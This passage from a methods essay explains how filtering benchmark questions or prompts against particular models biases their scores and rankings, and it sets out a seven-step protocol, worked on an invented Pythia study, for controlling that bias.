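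The true figure could be quite different, because many attempts were revisions of the same question, no single early model would have passed 81%, and reviewers chose the final 2,500 questions from the 13,000. But the gain clearly depends on the pool, and nobody has reported scores for the questions the filter removed.

### Filtering against one model at a time

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough early study of which models such filters put at a disadvantage. It used each of 18 models of BERT's generation, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in turn as the "adversary" that filtered the questions. The questions came from MNLI, the similar SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

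For each adversary, Phang and colleagues:

1. Fine-tuned the model on a small part of the training data.
2. Trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions.
3. Removed the test questions that a large enough share of the classifiers got right.
4. Repeated steps 2 and 3 until few easy questions were left.

They then fine-tuned all 18 models separately on the full training data and ranked them on the questions that remained.

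Stronger adversaries left harder questions for every model. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it, and guessing gives about 33%. The scores were then so close together that a few questions could move a model several places, and the rankings on MNLI and SNLI changed greatly from one adversary to another. On the common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, although the exact order depended on the adversary.

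Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings, and both could be true. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are guessing.

The penalty for the adversary is clearer. When the filter used the same pretrained model that a contestant was based on, the contestant nearly always fell several places and never rose. A model at the top of a ranking can only fall, so any reshuffling would cause some of these drops, but random reshuffling would move models in the middle up about as often as down. The contestants were also separate fine-tuned copies that hadn't supplied the answers used for filtering, so their weaknesses must have come from the shared base model.

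A smaller comparison covered questions that people had written specifically to fool a model. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored around chance. A model does worse than guessing only when something steers it to wrong answers, and the writers had looked for questions that would do this to RoBERTa-Large.

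Filtering also raised the proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed, and stronger adversaries raised it more. Some of these questions may be difficult or ambiguous, and others mislabelled. In either case, comparisons between models depend on the questions with the least certain answers.

### Why a panel member's own vote counts against it

Most recent benchmarks filter questions with a panel of several models, as MMLU-Pro did. Li proved that a panel member's own vote can't raise its score on the kept questions. To see why, suppose a benchmark keeps a question if fewer than half of models A, B, C and D solve it, meaning at most one does.

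| Question | How many of B, C and D solve it | Model A | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | solves it | 1 | kept |
| 2 | 3 | fails it | 3 | removed |
| 3 | 1 | fails it | 1 | kept |
| 4 | 1 | solves it | 2 | removed |

The benchmark would keep question 1 and remove question 2 whatever A answered. Exactly one of the other models solves each of questions 3 and 4, so A's result decides whether they stay. The benchmark keeps question 3 because A fails it and removes question 4 because A solves it.

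Now let an outside model, U, take A's seat. The kept set changes only on questions like 3 and 4, and only if U and A disagree. If U solves question 3, the benchmark drops a question that A fails. If U fails question 4, the benchmark gains a question that A solves. Both changes improve A's score. Li's identity gives the size of the improvement:

A's score without its vote − A's score with its vote = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) ÷ n

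Here s is A's score on the questions kept when U votes, e is the number of questions kept only when A votes, l is the number kept only when U votes, and n is the total number kept when A votes. No quantity on the right-hand side can be negative, so A's vote can only lower its score or leave it unchanged.

For example, suppose the panel with U keeps 50 questions and A solves 20 of them, or 40%. Replacing U's vote with A's adds six questions that A fails and removes four that it solves, so A now solves 16 of 52, or 31%. The formula gives the same drop of nine points: (6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 52 = 0.092.

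If the benchmark scores new answers from A, or another model's answers, selecting the questions this way could raise or lower the score. It lowers the score if those answers tend to be wrong where A was wrong and right where A was right.

In Li's test with BigCodeBench's two prompt formats, being on a panel whose answers selected the tasks lowered a model's score. Members of eight-model panels lost 4.05 points on the answers used for selection and 1.24 points on their answers in the other format. The scores of models on neither panel hardly changed, so the kept tasks were not just harder for everyone.

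Relatives of panel members had an average disadvantage of 0.66 points. The disadvantage was statistically detectable in six of the seven model lines (all but Mistral), and in those six it ranged from 0.33 to just under 1 point. Only the Qwen line had enough models to test with 16-model panels, and with panels of that size Li could no longer detect the disadvantage.

Larger panels reduce the penalty for panel members more on some benchmarks than on others. On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved a member's penalty. On MMLU the penalty fell more slowly, and having related models on the panel lowered a member's score by a further 0.25 to 1.26 points. This additional loss did not decline steadily as the panels grew.

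### How well rankings survive

A penalty of a point or two may not change which model ranks higher. To check, Li compared results on all of MMLU with results on the 6,580 original MMLU questions that are still in MMLU-Pro. The comparison tests the filter and the reviewers' removals together, because the individual votes of the eight filter models aren't available and the release doesn't show which step removed each question.

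Five of the filter models have archived MMLU results from other runs. On the retained questions, they scored an average of 1.68 points lower than similarly accurate models outside the filter, after adjusting for the difference between the two groups on the full set. The penalty was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13B, 2.02 for Llama-2-7B and about one point each for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, while Yi-6B did about a point better than expected. Li made a similar estimate using MMLU-Pro's own versions of the questions, which have more answer options, and found an average penalty of 1.57 points. This second result is weak evidence, because about 14% of comparison groups made up of other models had a penalty at least that large.

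Li then counted the pairs of models that changed order between the full set and the retained questions.

| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Range for random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter models and unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| Only those scoring at least 30% on the retained questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Most of the 261 changes in order involve models that are practically guessing. Of the unrelated models, 31 scored below 40% on the full set, and all of these scored between 24.2 and 27.3% on the retained questions. With 6,580 questions, luck alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the order within that range means little. Among models clearly above chance, the order changed no more than it would on a random subset of the same size. In none of the 261 changes did one model have a statistically clear lead on the full set and the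 other a statistically clear lead on the retained questions.

Li found 36 established reversals after adding 79 models that other developers had made from the filter models. In every one, the model that lost its lead descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B, the line that had four of the eight votes. The difficulty of the retained questions doesn't fully explain this. Pairs of a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated model changed order 315 times, compared with 34–44 times in subsets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and position of the right answer. The matching wasn't perfect, and the reviewers' decisions may have contributed.

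Results were more reassuring for BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 tasks that few models solved. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 changed order, which was within the range for random subsets, and there were no established reversals. A ranking on a filtered benchmark is therefore usually reliable for models that score well above chance and have no connection to the models used for filtering. It is least reliable for weak models and for relatives of the models used for filtering.

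### A filter that worked for one model

Filters can also remove questions that allow shortcuts, such as those a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this by giving models only the four answer options for 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Wrong options often misquote the law, so someone who knows the law may be able to spot the right one.

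Ovcharov used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the filter model. Haiku saw each set of options eight times in random order, and Ovcharov dropped the question if it chose correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so Haiku could no longer use the shortcut on them.

The advantage persisted in stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same questions correctly without seeing them. After Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get from its preference for certain option letters, GPT-5.6 still had an advantage of 26.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 8.1, while the other ten models not used in the filtering had at most 1.5. In later tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage of 24.0 points, so the result isn't limited to one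 developer's models.

The stronger models might have memorised the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the material. But they were no better at picking the right answer blind on those questions than on the others.

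Haiku's filter did detect a real fault, since eleven of the twelve other models scored between 52 and 79% on the rejected questions from the options alone. But it could detect only the clues that Haiku could use. Haiku's score below 25% also shows that the filter kept questions on which Haiku reliably chose a wrong option. Ten of the twelve other models chose the same option as Haiku 42–53% of the time and GPT-5.6 only 35% of the time, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated to Haiku's.

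This result covers one exam and one filter model, and Ovcharov doesn't claim that every such filter would fail. But a low score for the filter model is poor evidence that a question set is clean, or even hard, because choosing questions that the model got wrong would produce a low score anyway.

### How a filter can make a gradual ability look sudden

The five invented models described earlier improve smoothly, with abilities from −2 to 2. A developer could filter the pool of 1,000 prompts against the three weakest models and keep the roughly 375 that all three fail.

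| Ability | −2 (filter) | −1 (filter) | 0 (filter) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept prompts, answers used for the filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% | 67% |
| Kept prompts, new answers | 6% | 14% | 27% | 46% | 67% |
| Whole pool | 19% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 81% |

The scores in the first row stay at zero and then jump, which is the classic shape of emergence. They also rise in the expected order. When only two models were used to select the questions, their scores stood out from those of neighbouring models. Here, every model on the flat stretch was used, so no score looks out of place. When the models answer the questions again, the gradual rise returns.

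Ovcharov's data include a real case in which even outside models fall on the flat stretch. The table gives scores from the options alone for some of the models. The last column estimates the score on the whole exam by averaging the scores on the kept and rejected questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

| Model | Kept questions | Rejected questions | Whole exam (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
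| Nova Micro | 23% | 52% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 60% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% | 67% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26% | 67% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52% | 79% | 60% |

The models are in order of their accuracy when they could see the questions. On the whole exam, all of them beat chance without the question, and the scores climb steadily before a larger step to GPT-5.6. On the kept set, the first four are close to chance, because the filter removed most of the questions on which the weaker models showed this ability. The kept set alone could therefore wrongly suggest that only the best models can recognise the right answer without the question. The step to GPT-5.6 is 20 points on the kept set and 15 on the whole exam, so the filter didn't create it. The scores on rejected questions come from a sample of 200, so differences of a few points between neighbouring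 models are uncertain.

Filters can also distort comparisons by size when they use only the smaller models in a family. Llama-2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the two smaller ones were among the models used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro. On the retained MMLU questions, Llama-2-13B's penalty was more than five points. A researcher who plots the family's scores on those questions could therefore overstate the gain from 13 to 70 billion parameters by up to about five points. The error would be smaller if the largest model makes some of the same mistakes as the smaller ones.

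## How to design a study that controls for the selection

Researchers can still learn from separating prompts if they score the models on answers that weren't used to choose the prompts, and then check what besides size could have made the small model fail. The seven steps below are in order.

A hypothetical study shows what each step does. A team suspects that Pythia models with 410 million parameters can continue some repeating number sequences that models with 70 million parameters can't. Ten training runs are public at each size, so the team can repeat the comparison with models that differ from the first pair only in their seed. The pool has 1,000 prompts, and because we made up the results, we know why the small model fails each one.

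| Prompts in the pool | Solve rate, 70M | Solve rate, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| 250 easy | 90% | 90% |
| 250 hard | 10% | 10% |
| 200 toss-ups | 50% | 50% |
| 200 that depend on the wording | 90% or 10% | 90% or 10% |
| 40 that this 70M training run fails | 10% (90% in other runs) | 90% |
| 60 that depend on size | 10% | 90% |

On the wording-dependent prompts, each wording has an even chance of suiting each model. A model solves the prompt 90% of the time if the wording suits it and 10% if it doesn't. The other 70M runs pass the 40 prompts in the fifth row, but each fails 40 of the easy prompts. Over the whole pool, the small model scores 46% and the mid-size model 54%. Only the 60 prompts in the last row support a claim about size, and the team doesn't know which prompts those are.

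### 1. State the claim and the pool

Before running any model, the team writes down how it will mark the answers and which models and prompts the claim covers. A study can test the claim that 410M Pythia models continue sequences of two to eight repeating numbers more often than 70M ones, but not the claim that larger models recognise patterns, because nobody could draw a random prompt from everything that broader claim covers.

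Li similarly recommends declaring the full set of items a benchmark comparison is meant to cover, along with the metric. One benchmark for predicting links between word meanings had left out some candidate answers. When Li added them back, the order of two models reversed on one metric but not on another.

Writing down the claim before selecting prompts takes almost no effort and stops the team from changing the claim to fit the prompts that remain. It does not correct for models passing or failing prompts by chance.

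### 2. Choose by content where possible

If the team has a theory about what small models find hard, it can choose prompts by a feature of their content, such as the length of the repeating unit. The choice then doesn't depend on any model's answers, so lucky or unlucky answers can't affect it. Liu and colleagues designed their 91 tasks in advance in this way. The scores still depend on the wording of the prompts and the training run, and they apply only to prompts with the chosen feature.

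A team that first selected prompts by their outcomes can also control for the selection by writing new prompts based on content. Suppose the team reads the prompts it kept and suspects that long repeating units make them difficult. It can then write 200 new prompts with long units and report the scores on all of them. The luck that put the original prompts in the kept set does not affect scores on the new ones.

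In the invented study the team has no theory yet, so it has to search by outcome.

### 3. Record the whole selection

Each model answers each of the 1,000 prompts eight times, which takes 16,000 model calls. The team counts a prompt as failed if at most two answers are right and as passed if at least six are. The expected counts are:

- 143 separating prompts
- 50 reverse prompts
- 282 prompts that both models pass
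- 282 that both models fail
- 243 on which at least one model falls between the cut-offs

The search is much more accurate with eight answers per prompt than with one. With one answer, the team would have kept about 226 prompts, including 50 toss-ups and 45 easy or hard prompts on which the models are equally good. It would also have missed 11 of the 60 prompts that depend on size. The eight-answer rule keeps 56 of those 60 and only about four toss-ups.

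Subtracting the number of reverse prompts from the number of separating ones leaves 93. This corrects for luck in sampling and wording, which affects both models equally. But 37 of the 93 are prompts that this particular 70M run happens to fail, and you can't detect them from the counts.

The report should give the pool size, the selection rule and all of these counts. For benchmarks that models help to build, Li also asks developers to name the selecting models and their families, explain how the rule treats ties, keep every model's result on every item, and state whether the scored answers are the same ones used for selection. Readers can then work out the direction of the bias, and often its rough size.

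### 4. Measure again with fresh answers

The team now collects 32 new answers from each model on each of the 143 kept prompts, with the original wording unchanged. That takes 9,152 calls. On the answers used for selection, the small model scored 9% and the mid-size model 91%. On the new answers they score 11% and 89%, so the gap falls only from 82 points to 78. If the team had selected prompts using one answer from each model, the gap would have fallen from 100 points to 43.

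The small drop shows that luck in sampling is now a minor problem, but it doesn't rule out other harm from the selection. The kept set still includes the 46 wording-dependent prompts and the 37 failures of this training run, which look exactly like the 56 prompts that depend on size.

Researchers in computer vision learned the value of re-measurement from ImageNet-v2, a replication of the large set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. Its developers wanted new photographs that were as easy to recognise as the old ones. They had about ten people judge whether each photograph matched its label, and chose new photographs with approval rates that matched the originals. Image classifiers still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

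*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the approval rates. The new photographs came from a pool whose typical approval rate was probably lower, so a high measured rate was likely to be an overestimate. In the original measurements, the new set had a slightly higher approval rate than the old one, 73% against 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new people, the new set scored lower, 80.7% against 85.2%. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

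They compare the mistake to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. With enough fair coins, some will land heads on all of their first ten flips, and you can tell them from the rigged coins only by flipping again.

Engstrom and colleagues also used a simple model of the matching to work out how the bias depends on the number of judges, n. In this model, a share n ÷ (n + c) of the chosen set has the intended distribution, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. The constant c depends on how spread out the true approval rates are. With c = 4, the value they use for illustration, ten judges leave 29% of the set distributed like the pool, and 40 judges leave 9%. No finite number of judges removes the bias, so a study needs both careful measurements and new ones.

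In their study of self-training, Xu and colleagues used one set of answers to select problems of medium difficulty and another to measure the solve rate. They ran Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 10,999 problems, found 1,611 with a solve rate between 0.25 and 0.75, and kept the 1,163 nearest the middle of that range. The mean solve rate of these problems was 0.522 on the eight selection answers and 0.552 on 128 new answers. The same model solves about 83% of MATH-500, so regression towards the average of the wider pool would produce a small rise.

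The individual problems also spread out, and fewer were close to 0.5 than expected from the selection. This made the study less sensitive, because only problems near the cut-off can easily change status. The spread couldn't create false changes, because Xu and colleagues used the 128 new answers as their baseline and never reused the first eight.

Their study also offers a way to judge single problems without choosing a cut-off. They used Fisher's exact test to compare a trained model's 128 answers to each problem with a baseline of 1,408 answers, pooled from eleven evaluations of the untrained model. The test gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise if the right and wrong answers were shuffled at random between the two models.

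With many problems, some will pass such a test by luck, so Xu and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. A common way is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than 5% × its position in the list ÷ the number of tests. The problem with that p-value and all those before it count as findings.

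As a check, the researchers set aside each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. The procedure found no improvement in any of them. Across three seeds, training on a stronger model's answers improved performance on 33 to 37 of 60 competition problems, while training on the model's own majority answers improved performance on 19, 4 and 4. The method is less useful on the hardest problems. On the ten with no correct answer in the baseline, the difference between the two kinds of training wasn't statistically significant.

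Eight answers from each model are weak evidence about one prompt. If a prompt just meets the invented team's rule, with two right answers from the small model and six from the mid-size one, this test gives a p-value of 0.066. That would not be significant at the 5% level even if the prompt were the only one in the study. With 32 answers from each model and the same proportions right, 8 against 24, the p-value is well below 0.001.

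### 5. Change the wording and the training run

To remove luck in wording, the team writes four new versions of each kept prompt and collects eight answers to each from both models, another 9,152 calls. It should write the new versions without looking at how either model answers them. The small model's score rises from 11% to 24%, the mid-size model's falls from 89% to 76%, and the gap shrinks to 52 points. Because these answers are also fresh, a team with little money could skip re-measuring the original wording, but it would then not know how much the gap shrank because of wording and how much because of sampling.

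The team then gives the same four versions to the nine other training runs at each size. Collecting two answers per version takes 20,592 calls. The 410M runs still average 76%. The other 70M runs average 45%, because they pass the 37 prompts that only the original run fails. The remaining gap of 31 points is the study's first comparison of the two sizes rather than of two particular models.

For a claim about size, the statistical test has to treat each training run as one observation. Fisher's test on pooled answers would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A suitable alternative compares the solve rates of the nine 70M runs on a prompt with those of the nine 410M runs. There are 48,620 ways to divide 18 runs into two groups of nine, and only one puts the nine highest solve rates in the 410M group. If every 410M run has a higher solve rate than every 70M run, the p-value is therefore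 1 in 48,620, which remains significant after correction for 143 prompts.

With three runs at each size, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, so no single prompt could show a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. The team could still report the average gap over all the kept prompts.

This step does not control for factors that all the runs share. All the Pythia models learned from the same text. If that text contains few repeating sequences, every small run may fail for that reason, and a 70M model trained on better data might pass.

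### 6. Test models that took no part

The team next tests the new versions on four other Pythia sizes, with 31 million, 160 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and on two small models from Meta's OPT family. It also tests them on the models from the nine extra training runs at 160 million parameters. These tests take 37,752 calls in total.

Suppose the four sizes score 45, 60, 76 and 76%. The original 70M model scored 24% on the same questions, well below the 31M model, which is another sign that it was an unlucky run. If the team replaces its score with the average of the other 70M runs, the scores are 45% at 31 and 70 million parameters, 60% at 160 million, and 76% from 410 million upwards. The rise takes two steps, so the team shouldn't describe it as a sudden jump between 70 and 410 million.

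The 60% at 160 million parameters could mean that every run of that size solves the size-dependent prompts about half the time, or that half of the runs nearly always solve them and the rest hardly ever do. The ten public runs will show which. If the OPT models show a similar rise, the claim extends beyond Pythia. Otherwise, the cause may lie in Pythia's training text or design, and the team should limit the claim to that family.

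Testing many model sizes brings back a selection problem, because the team will be tempted to report only the steepest step between sizes. In noisy data, that step is usually steeper than it would be with new data, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a correction for leaderboards. They repeatedly draw m tasks at random, with replacement, from a benchmark's N tasks and rank the models on each sample. For each sample, they subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. The average difference, multiplied by √(m ÷ N) because the full benchmark is less noisy than the samples, estimates how much the published top score is inflated. They use samples smaller than the benchmark because the usual method, with m equal to N, can be unreliable when several models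 are nearly tied.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems shared the top score of 79.2%, and the correction lowered it to 78.3%. The researchers tested the method on 14 benchmarks by splitting the tasks in half at random, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score on the half used to pick it was too high by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. The largest adjustment, 3.86 points, was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

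The invented team could resample its prompts in the same way to correct the steepest step in score between neighbouring model sizes, although the researchers tested the method only on leaderboards. The method corrects for choosing a winner on a fair sample of tasks. It can't correct a score gap measured on the same answers used to select the prompts, because that selection makes the sample unfair. If the small model failed every kept prompt and the mid-size model passed every one, each random sample of those prompts would also give 0% and 100%, and the estimated correction would be zero.

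### 7. Compare with a random sample and with the model itself

The last step has two controls. For the first, the team draws 143 prompts at random from the pool of 1,000 and repeats steps 5 and 6 on them, which takes 67,496 calls. The two models used to select prompts score about 46% and 54% on this random sample, a gap of 8 points, give or take about 5. On the kept prompts, the gap between the same models was 52 points, also measured with new wordings.

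The best recent example of this control concerns tasks rather than single prompts. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared a system from their own company with language models that answered directly. The system uses a language model to extract the facts of a case and an ordinary program to apply the legal rule. They first chose three tasks from the public collection LegalBench that combined several conditions, because they expected the models to find these hard. They then used a random number generator to pick six more, and fixed that choice before reading the task descriptions.

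On the three curated tasks, the system's lead over Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 41 points, but that is the largest of six results and comes from only 27 cases. On the random tasks, Simpson and colleagues put the lead at 1 to 3 points, with single results ranging from 1.8 points behind to 7.1 ahead. Pooling the cases gives a fairer comparison. The system then led Sonnet by 21 points on the curated tasks and about 1 point on the random ones, and it led Opus by 8 points and 1.5 points. Neither lead on the random tasks was statistically significant.

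Selection bias doesn't account for the whole drop. The random tasks mostly required sorting a single clause or text into a category, and Simpson and colleagues had predicted that their system would help less with such tasks. Its lead on the curated tasks may be real for rules with several conditions. But the team had also adjusted the system's instructions using all the test cases of the curated tasks, which could have inflated that lead. For the random tasks, they set half of the cases aside until the end.

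Their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show why the prompt wording has to vary as well. On one randomly chosen task, about contract clauses, the system led GPT-5.4 by 44 points. Most of that gap came from the worked examples in the prompt, which led GPT-5.4 to answer "yes" almost every time. When the examples were removed, its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 92.9%, and the system's lead fell to about 5 points. Choosing tasks at random did not protect against a prompt that happened to favor one system over the other.

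The random sample also lets the invented team work out what happened on the prompts it discarded. If a selection removes a share W of the pool, Li gives the relationship

gap on the pool = (1 − W) × gap on the kept prompts + W × gap on the discarded prompts

Here W is 0.857, and the gap is 8 points on the pool and 78 points on the kept prompts in their original wording, so the gap on the discarded prompts must be about −4 points. The small model does better on the 857 discarded prompts because they include all of the reverse prompts and very few that favour the mid-size model.

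Weighting the kept prompts by difficulty might seem an easier way to estimate results for the full pool. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score always depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, and that researchers should choose this mix deliberately. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the mismatch, d, as the average distance the questions would have to move to match the intended mix. If the gap between two models never changes faster than L points per unit of difficulty, the mismatch can distort the measured gap by at most L × d points. MATH-500 has a mismatch of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty, so with L = 50 the distortion could reach about 8 points.

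Their own adjustment removes questions instead of weighting them. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they kept a subset with a more even spread of difficulty and checked how closely its ranking of 12 models matched the rankings from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random subsets of the same size gave 0.895. Three of the eight benchmarks showed no improvement, and correlations over 12 models are imprecise, so the evidence for this adjustment is modest.

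For separating prompts, weighting by difficulty works only under favourable conditions, as in the earlier example of five smoothly improving models, where all prompts of equal difficulty were alike. Weighting the kept prompts to match the pool's mix of difficulties would turn the fresh scores of 37% and 56% into 33% and 50%, the same as the scores on the pool. Weighting would fail in the Pythia study because the toss-ups and the size-dependent prompts have the same average solve rate over the two models, so a difficulty scale based on those averages would rate them as equally difficult. No weighting can help if the scores come from the answers used for selection, because every kept prompt shows a large gap in those answers.

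The second control is to compare the small model with itself. The team repeats the search three times, keeping the small (70M) model's original answers and replacing the mid-size model's answers with something else. Each repeat takes 8,000 calls.

| Used in place of the 410M model | Separating prompts found |
|---|---|
| The same 70M model, same wording | 4 |
| The same 70M model, new wording | 50 |
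| Another 70M training run, same wording | 87 |
| The 410M model itself (the actual study) | 143 |

If the team ran only the first comparison, it would conclude that 139 of its 143 prompts reflect a difference in size. The comparison with another training run gives a much better estimate, because it includes every source of difference except size. Subtracting its 87 prompts from the 143 kept prompts leaves an estimated 56 that depend on size. In a real study, the team would repeat this second comparison with several training runs.

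### What each stage supports and what it costs

The whole study takes 184,144 calls, of which the original search accounts for less than a tenth.

| Stage | Calls | 70M score | 410M score | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers used for selection | 16,000 | 9% | 91% | The search found 143 separating and 50 reverse prompts |
| Fresh answers, same wording | 9,152 | 11% | 89% | These two models differ on these prompts as worded |
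| Four new wordings | 9,152 | 24% | 76% | These two models differ on these questions |
| Nine other runs at each size | 20,592 | 45% | 76% | Pythia models of these sizes differ on these questions |
| Other sizes and another family | 37,752 | | | How gradual the rise is, and whether it extends beyond Pythia |
| Random sample of the pool | 67,496 | 46% | 54% | How much the two models differ on the task as a whole |
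| The small size against itself | 24,000 | | | How many of the 143 prompts to attribute to size |

The scores for the random sample come from the two original models. The first two steps of the protocol require no model calls, but they define "these questions" and "the task as a whole."

Money is rarely the obstacle. Xu and colleagues spent $3,171 on training and 3.44 million answers in their self-training study, or about a tenth of a cent per answer. At that rate, the invented study would cost about $170. Their answers came from an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged about 1,500 tokens, so short answers from much smaller models should cost far less. Each of their experiments began with an evaluation of the same untrained model, so they could combine these evaluations into the pooled baseline at no extra cost. A team that compares several methods or sizes with one small model can do the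 same.

The supply of training runs is a harder limit, because most models above 410 million parameters have only one. With one run at each size, a researcher can still do everything except repeat the study over seeds. A reduced version would take 42,304 calls, covering the original search, new wordings of both the kept prompts and the random sample, and one self-comparison in a new wording. It would support a claim about two specific models but couldn't attribute their difference to size. It is better to state this limit than to treat saved checkpoints from a single run as separate runs.

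Researchers who can't collect new answers, for instance because a developer has withdrawn the model, can split the answers they have, but both halves will be noisier. If the invented team had to select on four answers instead of eight, with at most one right from the small model and at least three right from the mid-size one, it would admit about 20 toss-ups instead of four. Studies that count changes on individual prompts also need more data than studies of average accuracy. Xu and colleagues estimated that they needed about 249 changed problems per method to detect the difference they saw between two methods, and a pilot with 112 problems gave them only 24.

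Errors that models share are the hardest to remove. New answers from the same models repeat them, and so may answers from related models, as Li's panel experiments showed. Testing another family helps, but models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. Li therefore recommends reporting results for the models used for selection and related models separately from the rest. If scores on the kept prompts rise much more in the family used for selection than in unrelated families, the researcher should give the smaller figure as the estimate for models in general.
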